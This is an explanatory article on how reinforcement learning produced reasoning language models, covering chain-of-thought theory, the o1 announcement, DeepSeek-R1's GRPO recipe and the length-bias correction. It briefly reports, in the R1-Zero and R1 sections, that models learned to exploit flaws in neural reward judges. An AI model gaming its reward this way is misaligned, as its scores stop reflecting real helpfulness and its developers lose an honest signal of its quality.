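# Reasoning effort settings in commercial language models, and how reinforcement learning produced models that think before they answer

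## How a language model answers, and what it means for one to think first

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes intermediate text, sometimes many pages of it, before it gives an answer. Developers produce such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the score of each attempt determines how the model changes. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and the leading models have worked this way since. Vendors now let customers control the intermediate text, usually through an effort setting, a parameter sent with a request that has levels such as low, medium, high and max. A higher level generally makes the response slower and more expensive, and on some problems better.

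Writing more text can improve a language model's answer because of how the model produces text.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model computes how likely each possible token is to come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write this as a recursion in which f maps a text to its next token, and each step replaces the text x with x followed by f(x). A base model is one trained only to predict text this way, with no further training on tasks or preferences.

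Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer sends its input through a fixed stack of layers, and one trip through the stack (a forward pass) yields one new token. Each token therefore gets a roughly fixed amount of computation, however hard the question is. The amount grows somewhat as the text gets longer, because every layer draws on the earlier text, but the number of operations that can happen one after another stays the same. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, describe this as a difference between width and depth. A longer input makes the computation wider, but it gets deeper only when the model writes a token and feeds it back in.

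*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which a model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 when it replies at once. When it first writes that 23 − 20 = 3, and then that 3 + 6 = 9, it gives the correct answer, 9.

In the direct reply, the layers have to subtract, hold the result in the network's internal numbers and add 6 before the first digit of the answer appears. In the worked reply, no pass has to do more than one operation. The 3 is already in the text, so the pass that produces the 9 only has to read it and add. A deep network can easily do two operations, and current models do sums this small without writing anything down. But a problem can require any number of operations, and the network has a fixed number of layers.

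### What written steps add in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal made this intuition precise using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Someone given five cups in a row and a long list of swaps, such as first with third and then second with fifth, can find where each cup ends up by making the swaps in order and remembering only the current arrangement. A device that works this way, with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them, is called a finite-state machine.

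A transformer that must answer immediately cannot imitate every such machine on inputs of every length, no matter how its developers set its parameters. The problems it can solve all fall within a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth and moderate size can handle, and complexity theorists widely conjecture that problems like the cups lie outside it. What changes if the transformer may write some tokens first? According to Merrill and Sabharwal, that depends on how the number of tokens grows with the length of the input, n:

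- If it grows only as the logarithm of n, so that doubling the input adds a constant number of steps, very little changes. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem where so few steps would help.
- If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can imitate any finite-state machine. For the cups, it can write down the new arrangement after each swap.
- If it may grow as any fixed power of n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is also a fixed power of n.

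A more general pair of bounds underlies the list. A transformer can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by writing t tokens. Conversely, an ordinary machine needs at most about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reproduce what a transformer does with t tokens on an input of length n. Written tokens are therefore a resource much like running time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows, under different assumptions about numerical precision, that T written steps are enough to solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can solve.

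These results have limits when applied to real models. The positive results use a slightly idealized transformer, with simplified attention (the mechanism by which a layer uses information from earlier in the text) and a modified normalization step. They also show only that suitable parameters exist. *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* (Quanta Magazine, 2024) cautions that training won't necessarily find them. The negative results rule out only perfect performance on all inputs, so a model might fail on a few strange cases and still handle the rest.

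He and colleagues partly close both gaps. They trained small transformers, most of them with four layers, on an algebraic version of the cups problem, which involves combining up to 128 rearrangements of five objects into one. On long inputs, a fixed-depth circuit can do essentially no better than guess at this task, even on average. Models that wrote out the running result after each rearrangement solved every length tested. Models that answered directly did well on short inputs, but their accuracy collapsed when the inputs became too long for their depth. Adding layers only increased the length at which this happened.

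Nobody knows how well a model could do on ordinary benchmarks in a single pass. But when He and colleagues erased the written steps of open reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points, which is good evidence that the models need the text. Researchers dispute whether the text is also an accurate record of the computation.

### Prompting for a chain of thought

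Researchers had models write out intermediate steps before much of this theory existed. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained transformers to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" while adding long numbers or tracing the execution of computer programs. They reported large improvements on both tasks.

Wei and colleagues then found that a large enough model needed no extra training. They placed eight worked examples in the prompt, the text a model receives before it replies, and the model imitated their format on a new question. They called the steps written before the answer a chain of thought. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the method raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%.

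The gains were largest on complicated problems. On problems that take a single step, the method made almost no difference or did slight harm. It helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought and often did worse than when they answered directly.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content of the chain mattered, or only the additional passes through the network. They had a model replace its reasoning with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy was about the same as without a chain, and it was also about the same when the model wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both results fit the account above. A row of dots gives the model more passes but carries no intermediate results between them, and the model cannot use reasoning it writes after the answer to produce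 that answer. Other researchers have since found that filler tokens can reproduce some of the gains of a chain. The theorems of He and colleagues allow for this, but they also imply that filler cannot raise a transformer's abilities above those of a fixed-depth circuit.

The worked examples turned out to be optional. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", let it continue, and then prompted it again for the final answer. With an OpenAI model of the time, this raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step arithmetic problems. The phrase did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

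However, a prompt gets the model to write steps like those in its training text, which consists mostly of finished explanations because people seldom publish their false starts. Prompting does not favor steps that lead to correct answers over steps that merely look like an explanation.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This method doesn't require examples of good reasoning to copy, but it does require a reliable way to score large numbers of attempts.

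Checkable answers, which a program can mark right or wrong without a human judge, are therefore important. The AIME, an American high-school mathematics exam, has 15 questions whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program can compare the last number a model writes with the answer key. For programming problems, the program runs the model's solution on test cases and checks the output. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, calls programming-contest problems "objectively gradable" for this reason. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes a recent training run of this type on about 10,000 such problems. At each step, the model wrote solutions to a batch of 16 problems and the system ran them. The results determined the rewards, which an algorithm called GRPO used to update the model.

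Many checkable problems also have solutions that are much easier to recognize than to find. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, gives the example of a Sudoku in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Someone with unlimited time could try one possibility after another and would know when the grid was right. But Brown says that a person who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan won't be helped by two years of thought. On this view, extra reasoning should help most where a model can test its own candidate answers as it works.

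Checkable mathematics and code had existed for a long time, but several sources suggest that this kind of training became viable only with the base models of about 2024. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* points to more mature training tools and, above all, better base models to start from.

### The announcement of o1

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME on average, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. OpenAI attributed the difference to reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, through which o1 learned to correct its mistakes and abandon approaches that were not working. Hunter Lightman, another of its researchers, recalled in the Sequoia Capital interview how striking it was for the team to see a model get stuck, write that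 something was wrong, and look for another approach.

Vendors call this activity "thinking." OpenAI uses the word freely in its announcement, whereas the later *Competitive Programming* paper puts "reason" and "think through" in quotation marks. From here on, saying that a model thinks means only that it writes reasoning tokens, the tokens of a chain of thought that come before or between the parts of its visible output. The word implies nothing about what else might be happening inside the model.

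The most influential part of the announcement was a pair of charts showing accuracy on the AIME, measured as pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. The first plots accuracy against training compute, the computation OpenAI used for reinforcement learning before the model's release. The second plots it against test-time compute, the computation the finished model uses to answer. Accuracy rises steadily with compute in both charts.

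A developer trains a model once, and every later user benefits from that training, but each request needs its own test-time compute. An effort setting can change only the test-time compute.

The charts are also easy to misread because their horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that a straight line on such a chart means every further point of accuracy requires multiplying the compute by a constant factor, even though the line looks like healthy progress.

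OpenAI published the charts without numbers on either compute axis. Ord later worked out from the charts, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that each axis covers a factor of about 100, and a labeled version that OpenAI released afterward confirms this. Over that range, increasing test-time compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, or about 30 percentage points for every tenfold increase. Increasing training compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or about 16 points per tenfold increase. These figures describe one model on one exam, and neither line can stay straight for long, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

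Besides the axis labels, OpenAI withheld the training algorithm, the tasks and the size of the model. Users could read a summary that the model generated, but not the chain of thought itself. OpenAI's stated reasons for hiding the chain of thought were user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the raw text available for monitoring. Outside researchers did receive a count of the hidden tokens, which *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) used to compare how long o1 worked on different tasks.

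With so little information available, even specialists guessed wrong about the basics of how o1 worked. That September, Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* that the model probably generated several candidates for each reasoning step in parallel and scored them as it went. By December, in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he was arguing for a much simpler explanation, that o1 was a single model writing one long chain of thought after a great deal of reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

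OpenAI also did not explain how it varied the test-time compute in the second chart. Lambert saw two possibilities that required no search. OpenAI might have told the model how long it could write, or it might have sampled many answers, sorted them by length and plotted the accuracy of each group. In the second case, the chart would not show that anyone could control the length. OpenAI did write in the announcement that it ran its evaluations at the "maximal test-time compute setting", which suggests that it had such a control. Customers had no such setting at launch. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the first detailed recipe for training a model of this kind.

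## How rewarding correct answers makes a model write long reasoning

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model. It then combined reinforcement learning with other kinds of training to make DeepSeek-R1, a model that people could use comfortably. R1-Zero's reward did not depend on response length, but its responses grew several times longer during training.

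### One training step

The algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a variant of an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), that needs less memory. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is the language model, and its actions are tokens. A training step has four parts:

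1. The model writes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at the same question. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives the rollout a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training procedure subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the rollout's advantage.
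4. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters. Every token in a rollout with a positive advantage becomes more likely in its context, and every token in a rollout with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an AIME problem and two of them end in the right number. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages in a group sum to zero, since two times 1.73 balances six times 0.58. Other results give other values:

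| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success changes the model more than a common one. If every attempt at a question succeeds or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from it, so training has to use questions that the model solves only some of the time.

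GRPO doesn't identify which part of a rollout deserves the credit. Every token of a correct rollout gets +1.73, even those in a mistake that the model later fixed, and every token of a wrong rollout gets −0.58, even if the first half was sound. The method works because these errors average out over many rollouts. If a habit appears in half of the correct rollouts and half of the wrong ones, the increases and decreases in its probability cancel. A habit that is more common in the correct rollouts becomes more likely overall.

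PPO, by contrast, usually relies on a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward an unfinished response will earn. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that describes both models, argues that this is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead of a prediction. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on competition mathematics with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse at its usual setting but almost as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantages are therefore that it needs less computation and is easier to run.

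### The objective

In step 4, the procedure changes the parameters so as to increase a quantity called the objective. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write GRPO's objective token by token. With a final term that DeepSeek includes and they leave out, it is:

J(θ) = E [ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) ] − β D

- θ stands for the model's parameters, and E for the average over training questions and the rollouts sampled for them.
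- G is the number of rollouts in a group, oᵢ is the i-th rollout, |oᵢ| is its length in tokens, and t counts through those tokens.
- Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i, the same for all its tokens.
- ρᵢₜ is a ratio of two probabilities for token t of rollout i. The numerator is the probability that the model gives the token now, and the denominator is the one it gave when it wrote the rollout.
- The clip function replaces a ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε, and one above 1 + ε with 1 + ε.
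- D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, and β sets the price of moving.

The ratio is needed because developers use each batch of rollouts for several updates, since generating text is slow. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 parts and updated the model once on each part. By the last part, the model was 15 updates away from the version that had written the text. At the first update, every ratio equals 1, and the procedure pushes each token's log-probability up or down with a weight of Aᵢ/|oᵢ|, the advantage divided by the length of the rollout.

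Clipping limits how much a batch can change any one token's probability. With ε at 0.2, if a token had a probability of 10% when the model wrote it, the increase stops once it reaches 12%. DeepSeek found that a low ε cut off learning for many tokens and hurt performance, and that a high ε could make training unstable. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, it set ε to 10, so clipping would stop an increase only after a token's probability had grown elevenfold.

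DeepSeek also set β very low, at 0.001, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. Liu and colleagues dropped the β term altogether. They explain that it is usually there to keep a model close to the kind of text that a learned reward model can score accurately, and that this is unnecessary when a program checks the answers instead.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. Developers usually fine-tune a base model on examples of good responses before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this stage because it hypothesized that human examples might limit what the model tried. It noted that people's written solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that went into them.

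A base model only continues text, so DeepSeek needed a template that made an answer the natural continuation. The template describes a conversation between a user and an assistant, in which the assistant first thinks through the reasoning "in the mind" and then gives the answer. One pair of markers encloses the reasoning and another encloses the answer. The question comes next, followed by the label for the assistant's turn. The template contains no advice about how to reason and no request to check anything.

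The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, both computed by fixed rules. The accuracy reward was for a correct final answer or working code, and the format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the right markers. *EFRame* (2025) points out a side effect of adding a second reward like this. When all the rollouts in a group are right, or all are wrong, the accuracy rewards cancel and the secondary reward alone determines the advantages.

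DeepSeek's training questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them. It also avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such a judge's flaws in long training runs. It had tried two more elaborate methods. One scored each intermediate step, but steps were hard to define and hard to judge reliably. The other was a tree search like that of the Go program AlphaGo, which struggled because a text can continue in an enormous number of ways. DeepSeek's simpler method reached scores similar to o1's without either.

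Each training step updated the model on 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek estimates that this cost $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour and excluding the cost of training the base model.

Over the run, pass@1 accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature* that September, gives the same figures. Most of the improvement came on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to 5, accuracy on the easiest three levels soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on level 5 climbed from about 55% to 90%.

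The average length of responses rose throughout training. Liu and colleagues later ran the base model and R1-Zero on 500 MATH questions and found that R1-Zero's responses were about eight times as long, for both correct and wrong answers. Correct answers averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero, while wrong answers averaged 1,039 and 8,206.

The content of the reasoning also changed. DeepSeek counted words that suggest reconsideration, such as "wait," "mistake," "verify" and "check," and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. The word "wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. In one rollout from partway through training, the model broke off an algebra problem, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment," and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek presents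 this as a sign that the model had developed its own problem-solving strategies. Researchers disagree about whether the base model already had such habits.

A change in the token limit complicates that account. Until step 8,200, DeepSeek cut rollouts off at 32,768 tokens. It then doubled the limit, and both accuracy and length jumped. A rollout that reaches the limit before it gives an answer earns no accuracy reward, so the lower limit had been discouraging the longest attempts. The surge in "wait" came at about the same time, so the new limit may have contributed to it, along with the model's gradual development.

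### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, and because it had trained only on reasoning tasks, it was poor at writing and ordinary conversation. DeepSeek dealt with this in four further stages, starting again from the base model:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of "cold-start" examples. These were correct R1-Zero solutions that people and another DeepSeek model had rewritten in a natural, conversational style.
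2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered performance on programming problems.
3. It used the resulting model to write a large number of solutions and kept the correct, readable ones. It combined about 600,000 of these with 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on the collection.
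4. It ran a final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. For the last 400, it added rewards from neural networks trained to judge helpfulness and harmlessness. It kept that part short because the model began to exploit those judges when the training went on longer.

The table shows results after each stage. Codeforces is a programming-contest site, IF-Eval measures how well the model follows instructions about format, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses.

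| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| After cold-start fine-tuning | 59.0% | 1,534 | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After the first reinforcement learning stage | 74.0% | 1,687 | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1,746 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 2,029 | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The cold-start examples made the model much better at following instructions but sharply lowered its AIME score. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss, and R1 ended level with OpenAI's o1, which scored 79.2% on the same exam. However, R1 still scored lower than its predecessor R1-Zero, whose output was unreadable, on two of DeepSeek's benchmarks. R1 solved 78.8% of a Chinese olympiad set, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero, and 71.5% of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions,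 compared with 75.8%.

These stages also explain why R1's reasoning sounds so human. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or use no pronoun, whereas R1 often writes "I" because DeepSeek chose first-person examples, believing users would find them more engaging. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this style may lead people to trust the model too much, and says the style comes from DeepSeek's design choices rather than from humanlike intelligence.

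### Distillation into small models

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to train six smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's output is called distillation. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the small models. Even the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

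Could a small model have reached the same level by trial and error? DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and compared it with the distilled version:

| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
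| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The comparison clearly favors distillation, but it leaves out the cost of training R1, which had to exist before smaller models could imitate it. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is the economical choice for small models, and that progress beyond the best existing models will still need large base models and more reinforcement learning. The two methods can also be combined. DeepSeek expected that adding reinforcement learning after distillation would improve the small models substantially, but left that work to others.

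GRPO needs some correct rollouts to learn from, which helps explain why some models improved and others did not. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on the AIME. Their responses got longer, but the models repeated themselves and could not use the extra text. Size was not the only factor, since Qwen2-Math-7B, which had seen much more mathematics in its earlier training, solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME after about 10,000 steps, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version.

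Distilled models also inherit the length of their teacher's responses. When Liu and colleagues limited the 7-billion-parameter distilled model to 3,000 tokens, it averaged 28.5% across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 54.7% at 8,000 tokens. They had also trained a model of the same size by reinforcement learning under a 3,000-token limit, and it averaged 51.4% within that limit.

### Do longer attempts succeed more often?

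DeepSeek says responses grew longer because longer reasoning works better. In the example with eight rollouts, suppose the two correct ones contain a check that caught an arithmetic slip, and the six wrong ones contain no checks. The tokens that opened those checks all get +1.73. On the next question, the model is slightly more likely to write "let me verify", and its responses become slightly longer. This can happen without a reward for length, as long as the longer rollouts in a group are right more often.

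Several of DeepSeek's results fit this account. The model improved most on the hardest problems, where extra steps should matter most, and accuracy and length both rose when DeepSeek raised the length limit. The finished R1 also writes more for harder problems, using fewer than 100 tokens for 1 + 1, fewer than 7,000 for the easier problems in a collection of 2024 competitions, and more than 18,000 for the hardest.

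Other evidence suggests that longer reasoning helps in a way that extra attempts do not. GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens per problem on that collection and solved 24.7%, while R1 wrote 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem and solved 61.8%. When DeepSeek gave GPT-4o 16 attempts at each problem and took the most common answer, accuracy barely improved, even though the attempts used more tokens in total than R1. A model can correct its earlier mistakes within one long chain of thought, but not across separate attempts. However, R1 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

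R1-Zero's wrong answers are longer on average than its correct ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because harder questions call for longer responses and also produce more errors. GRPO only compares attempts at the same question, so an average over different questions is weak evidence of whether it favors longer or shorter attempts.

They therefore ran a closer test on MATH questions where R1-Zero sometimes reconsidered its work. They sampled 100 responses to each question and compared those with self-reflection to those without. In nearly half of the cases, the reflective responses were no more accurate. This weakens the idea that every "wait" is a useful step. But the test used the fully trained model. Reinforcement learning keeps strengthening a habit only while it raises the score, so reflection could have been more useful earlier in training, when the model was still acquiring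 it.

This explanation fits the small models in DeepSeek's early experiments less well. Their responses grew longer although their accuracy did not improve, so something else must be able to make responses longer.

### The length bias

Liu and colleagues found a candidate in the objective itself. GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, so that all rollouts carry equal weight. As a result, a long rollout spreads the same advantage over more tokens. With two correct rollouts out of eight, the weights on each token are:

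| Rollout | Advantage | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1.73 | +0.00173 | +0.75 |
| Correct, 8,000 tokens | +1.73 | +0.00022 | +0.75 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.58 | −0.00058 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, 8,000 tokens | −0.58 | −0.00007 | −0.25 |

Only differences within a column matter, since developers can rescale a whole column by changing how large a step the procedure takes.

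If a rollout has gone wrong beyond repair by its 900th token, GRPO penalizes each token that leads to a wrong answer at 1,000 tokens eight times as much as it would if the answer came at 8,000. After many such updates, a model that can't reach a correct answer tends to keep writing. Once the model has a correct solution, finishing at 1,000 tokens earns eight times as much reward per token as finishing at 8,000, so the model learns to stop.

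The bias mainly makes failed responses longer, so it should affect average length most when a model fails often. This matches what happened with DeepSeek's small models on the AIME, although nobody has shown that the bias was the cause. The bias does not favor long responses in every case. If long and short attempts at a question succeed equally often, the positive and negative weights cancel within each length, as they do for any habit that is equally common among successes and failures.

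*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports a related experiment with a simpler fine-tuning method, in which models trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than models trained only on correct ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the same tendency in GRPO, where training only on correct rollouts favors short responses and training only on incorrect rollouts favors long ones.

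Liu and colleagues also found that five popular open-source implementations of PPO divide by length, although the formula for PPO does not. They guess that programmers carried the division over from the first phase of training, where it is harmless because every text has the same length. Other groups had reproduced R1-Zero's growth in length with PPO, but those reproductions don't settle whether GRPO was responsible for the growth, because the PPO software had the same flaw.

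### The correction and what it changed

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes two divisions. The first is by the length of the rollout. Without it, every token of a wrong answer gets the same penalty however long the answer is. In practice, the program divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. The second is by the standard deviation of the rewards. Without it, the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. Dividing by the standard deviation had doubled the advantages for a question the model solved half the time and tripled them for one it solved one time in eight, which gave very easy and very hard questions extra influence.

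They tested both versions on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, with MATH questions and a reward of 1 or 0. Responses grew longer with either algorithm while the reward was rising. When the reward began to level off, responses kept getting longer with standard GRPO but not with Dr. GRPO. On five test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than standard GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. A similar comparison with a Llama model showed the same pattern.

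The experiment suggests that both explanations are partly right. Responses still grew somewhat after the correction, and they did so while accuracy was improving, as expected if longer attempts do better. The growth that the correction removed had not improved accuracy. However, Dr. GRPO makes its two changes together, so the comparison can't show exactly how much of the difference came from the division by length.

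It is also unclear how much of the growth in R1-Zero's response length was an artifact. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a single unit and does not divide by length, so it does not show how DeepSeek's software weighted individual tokens. R1-Zero's correct answers grew eightfold in length, which is some evidence of a real benefit, because the bias from dividing by length favors short correct answers. This evidence is imperfect because R1-Zero solves many hard questions that the base model got wrong, and their long solutions raise the average.

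Response length may also depend on how training penalizes the model for moving away from the reference copy. PPO usually subtracts this penalty from the reward at every token, so the total adds up over a response, which DeepSeek says may implicitly discourage long responses. GRPO avoids this problem by putting the penalty in the objective instead of the reward. Because implementation details like these can lengthen or shorten responses, longer responses during training are weak evidence of better reasoning unless accuracy also rises.

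### Training in 2026

The repair, Dr. GRPO, has since become a standard tool. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists it as one of three main variants of GRPO and says the original flaw "quietly rewards longer wrong answers".

Reinforcement learning does not always make responses longer. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) applied it to a 15-billion-parameter model that had learned to write long reasoning from examples but had not previously been through reinforcement learning. The model became more accurate on four benchmarks, and its outputs became 30 to 50% shorter. The reward included a penalty for responses that came close to a limit of 16,000 tokens.

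Their algorithm, GSPO, computes one probability ratio for a whole response by averaging over its tokens, which again divides by length. The formula implies that each token's weight at the first update is the advantage divided by the length, exactly as in GRPO. The outputs still became shorter, so other parts of a training recipe can evidently outweigh the bias. The starting point also matters. R1-Zero began with short answers and had much to gain from longer ones, whereas Apriel-Reasoner began with long reasoning that it could trim.

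The bigger change since R1 is that developers have applied the same approach to a much wider range of tasks. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes an outside researcher who calls R1 "quite influential". When DeepSeek published its recipe, R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek had also done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because checking each attempt took too long. As a result, R1 improved less in software engineering than in math over DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. R1 solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, compared with 42.0% for V3. On the AIME, a math competition, R1 scored 79.8% and V3 scored 39.2%.

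Checkers can work outside mathematics, as they did in the training of Apriel-Reasoner. About 4,000 of its training tasks required the model to call a function, that is, to write a correctly formed request to another program. The checker required the exact name of the function and a valid set of arguments. For tasks with instructions such as a required format, the reward was the share of those instructions that the response satisfied.

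When training mixes several kinds of task, those whose rollouts finish sooner take up too large a share of the completed rollouts. Pardinas and colleagues wanted function calls to make up 10% of completed rollouts and logic puzzles 15%, but in the first recorded batch the shares were 20.5% and 5.7%. They had the system choose underrepresented tasks more often, which brought the shares almost exactly to their targets.

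Function calls of this kind take only one exchange. In a longer task, a rollout contains many rounds in which the model writes some reasoning, calls a tool and reads the result. The reward may come only at the end, for instance when the finished program passes its tests. In principle, GRPO can handle such a rollout unchanged, but it gives every action in the sequence the same advantage. One bad command among a hundred good ones is therefore harder to single out than one bad line in a short calculation. Each rollout also takes longer to produce.

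For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a model meant largely for long tasks with tools, DeepSeek reports no new training algorithm but substantial changes in the supply of tasks. The company fine-tuned the base model on examples, ran reinforcement learning, and then used a form of distillation in which the model learns from stronger versions on text it has written itself. It built automated systems to invent tasks and build the software environments where the model attempts them, and it increased the number of tasks and rollouts as training progressed.

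## Whether the training creates new ability or brings out what the model already had

R1-Zero solved about five times as many AIME problems after reinforcement learning as before it. The training may have given the model new ways of reasoning. Alternatively, the base model may already have been able to write such solutions but seldom did, and the training made them common. If that is all the training does, the base model's abilities limit what reinforcement learning can achieve.

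The training may just bring out ability the model already had, because a model learns only from its own attempts, and a solution it never writes can't earn a reward. But reinforcement learning has produced Go programs that found strategies nobody had taught them, which suggests it can also create new ability.

### Giving the base model more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, it could in some sense already solve it before the training.

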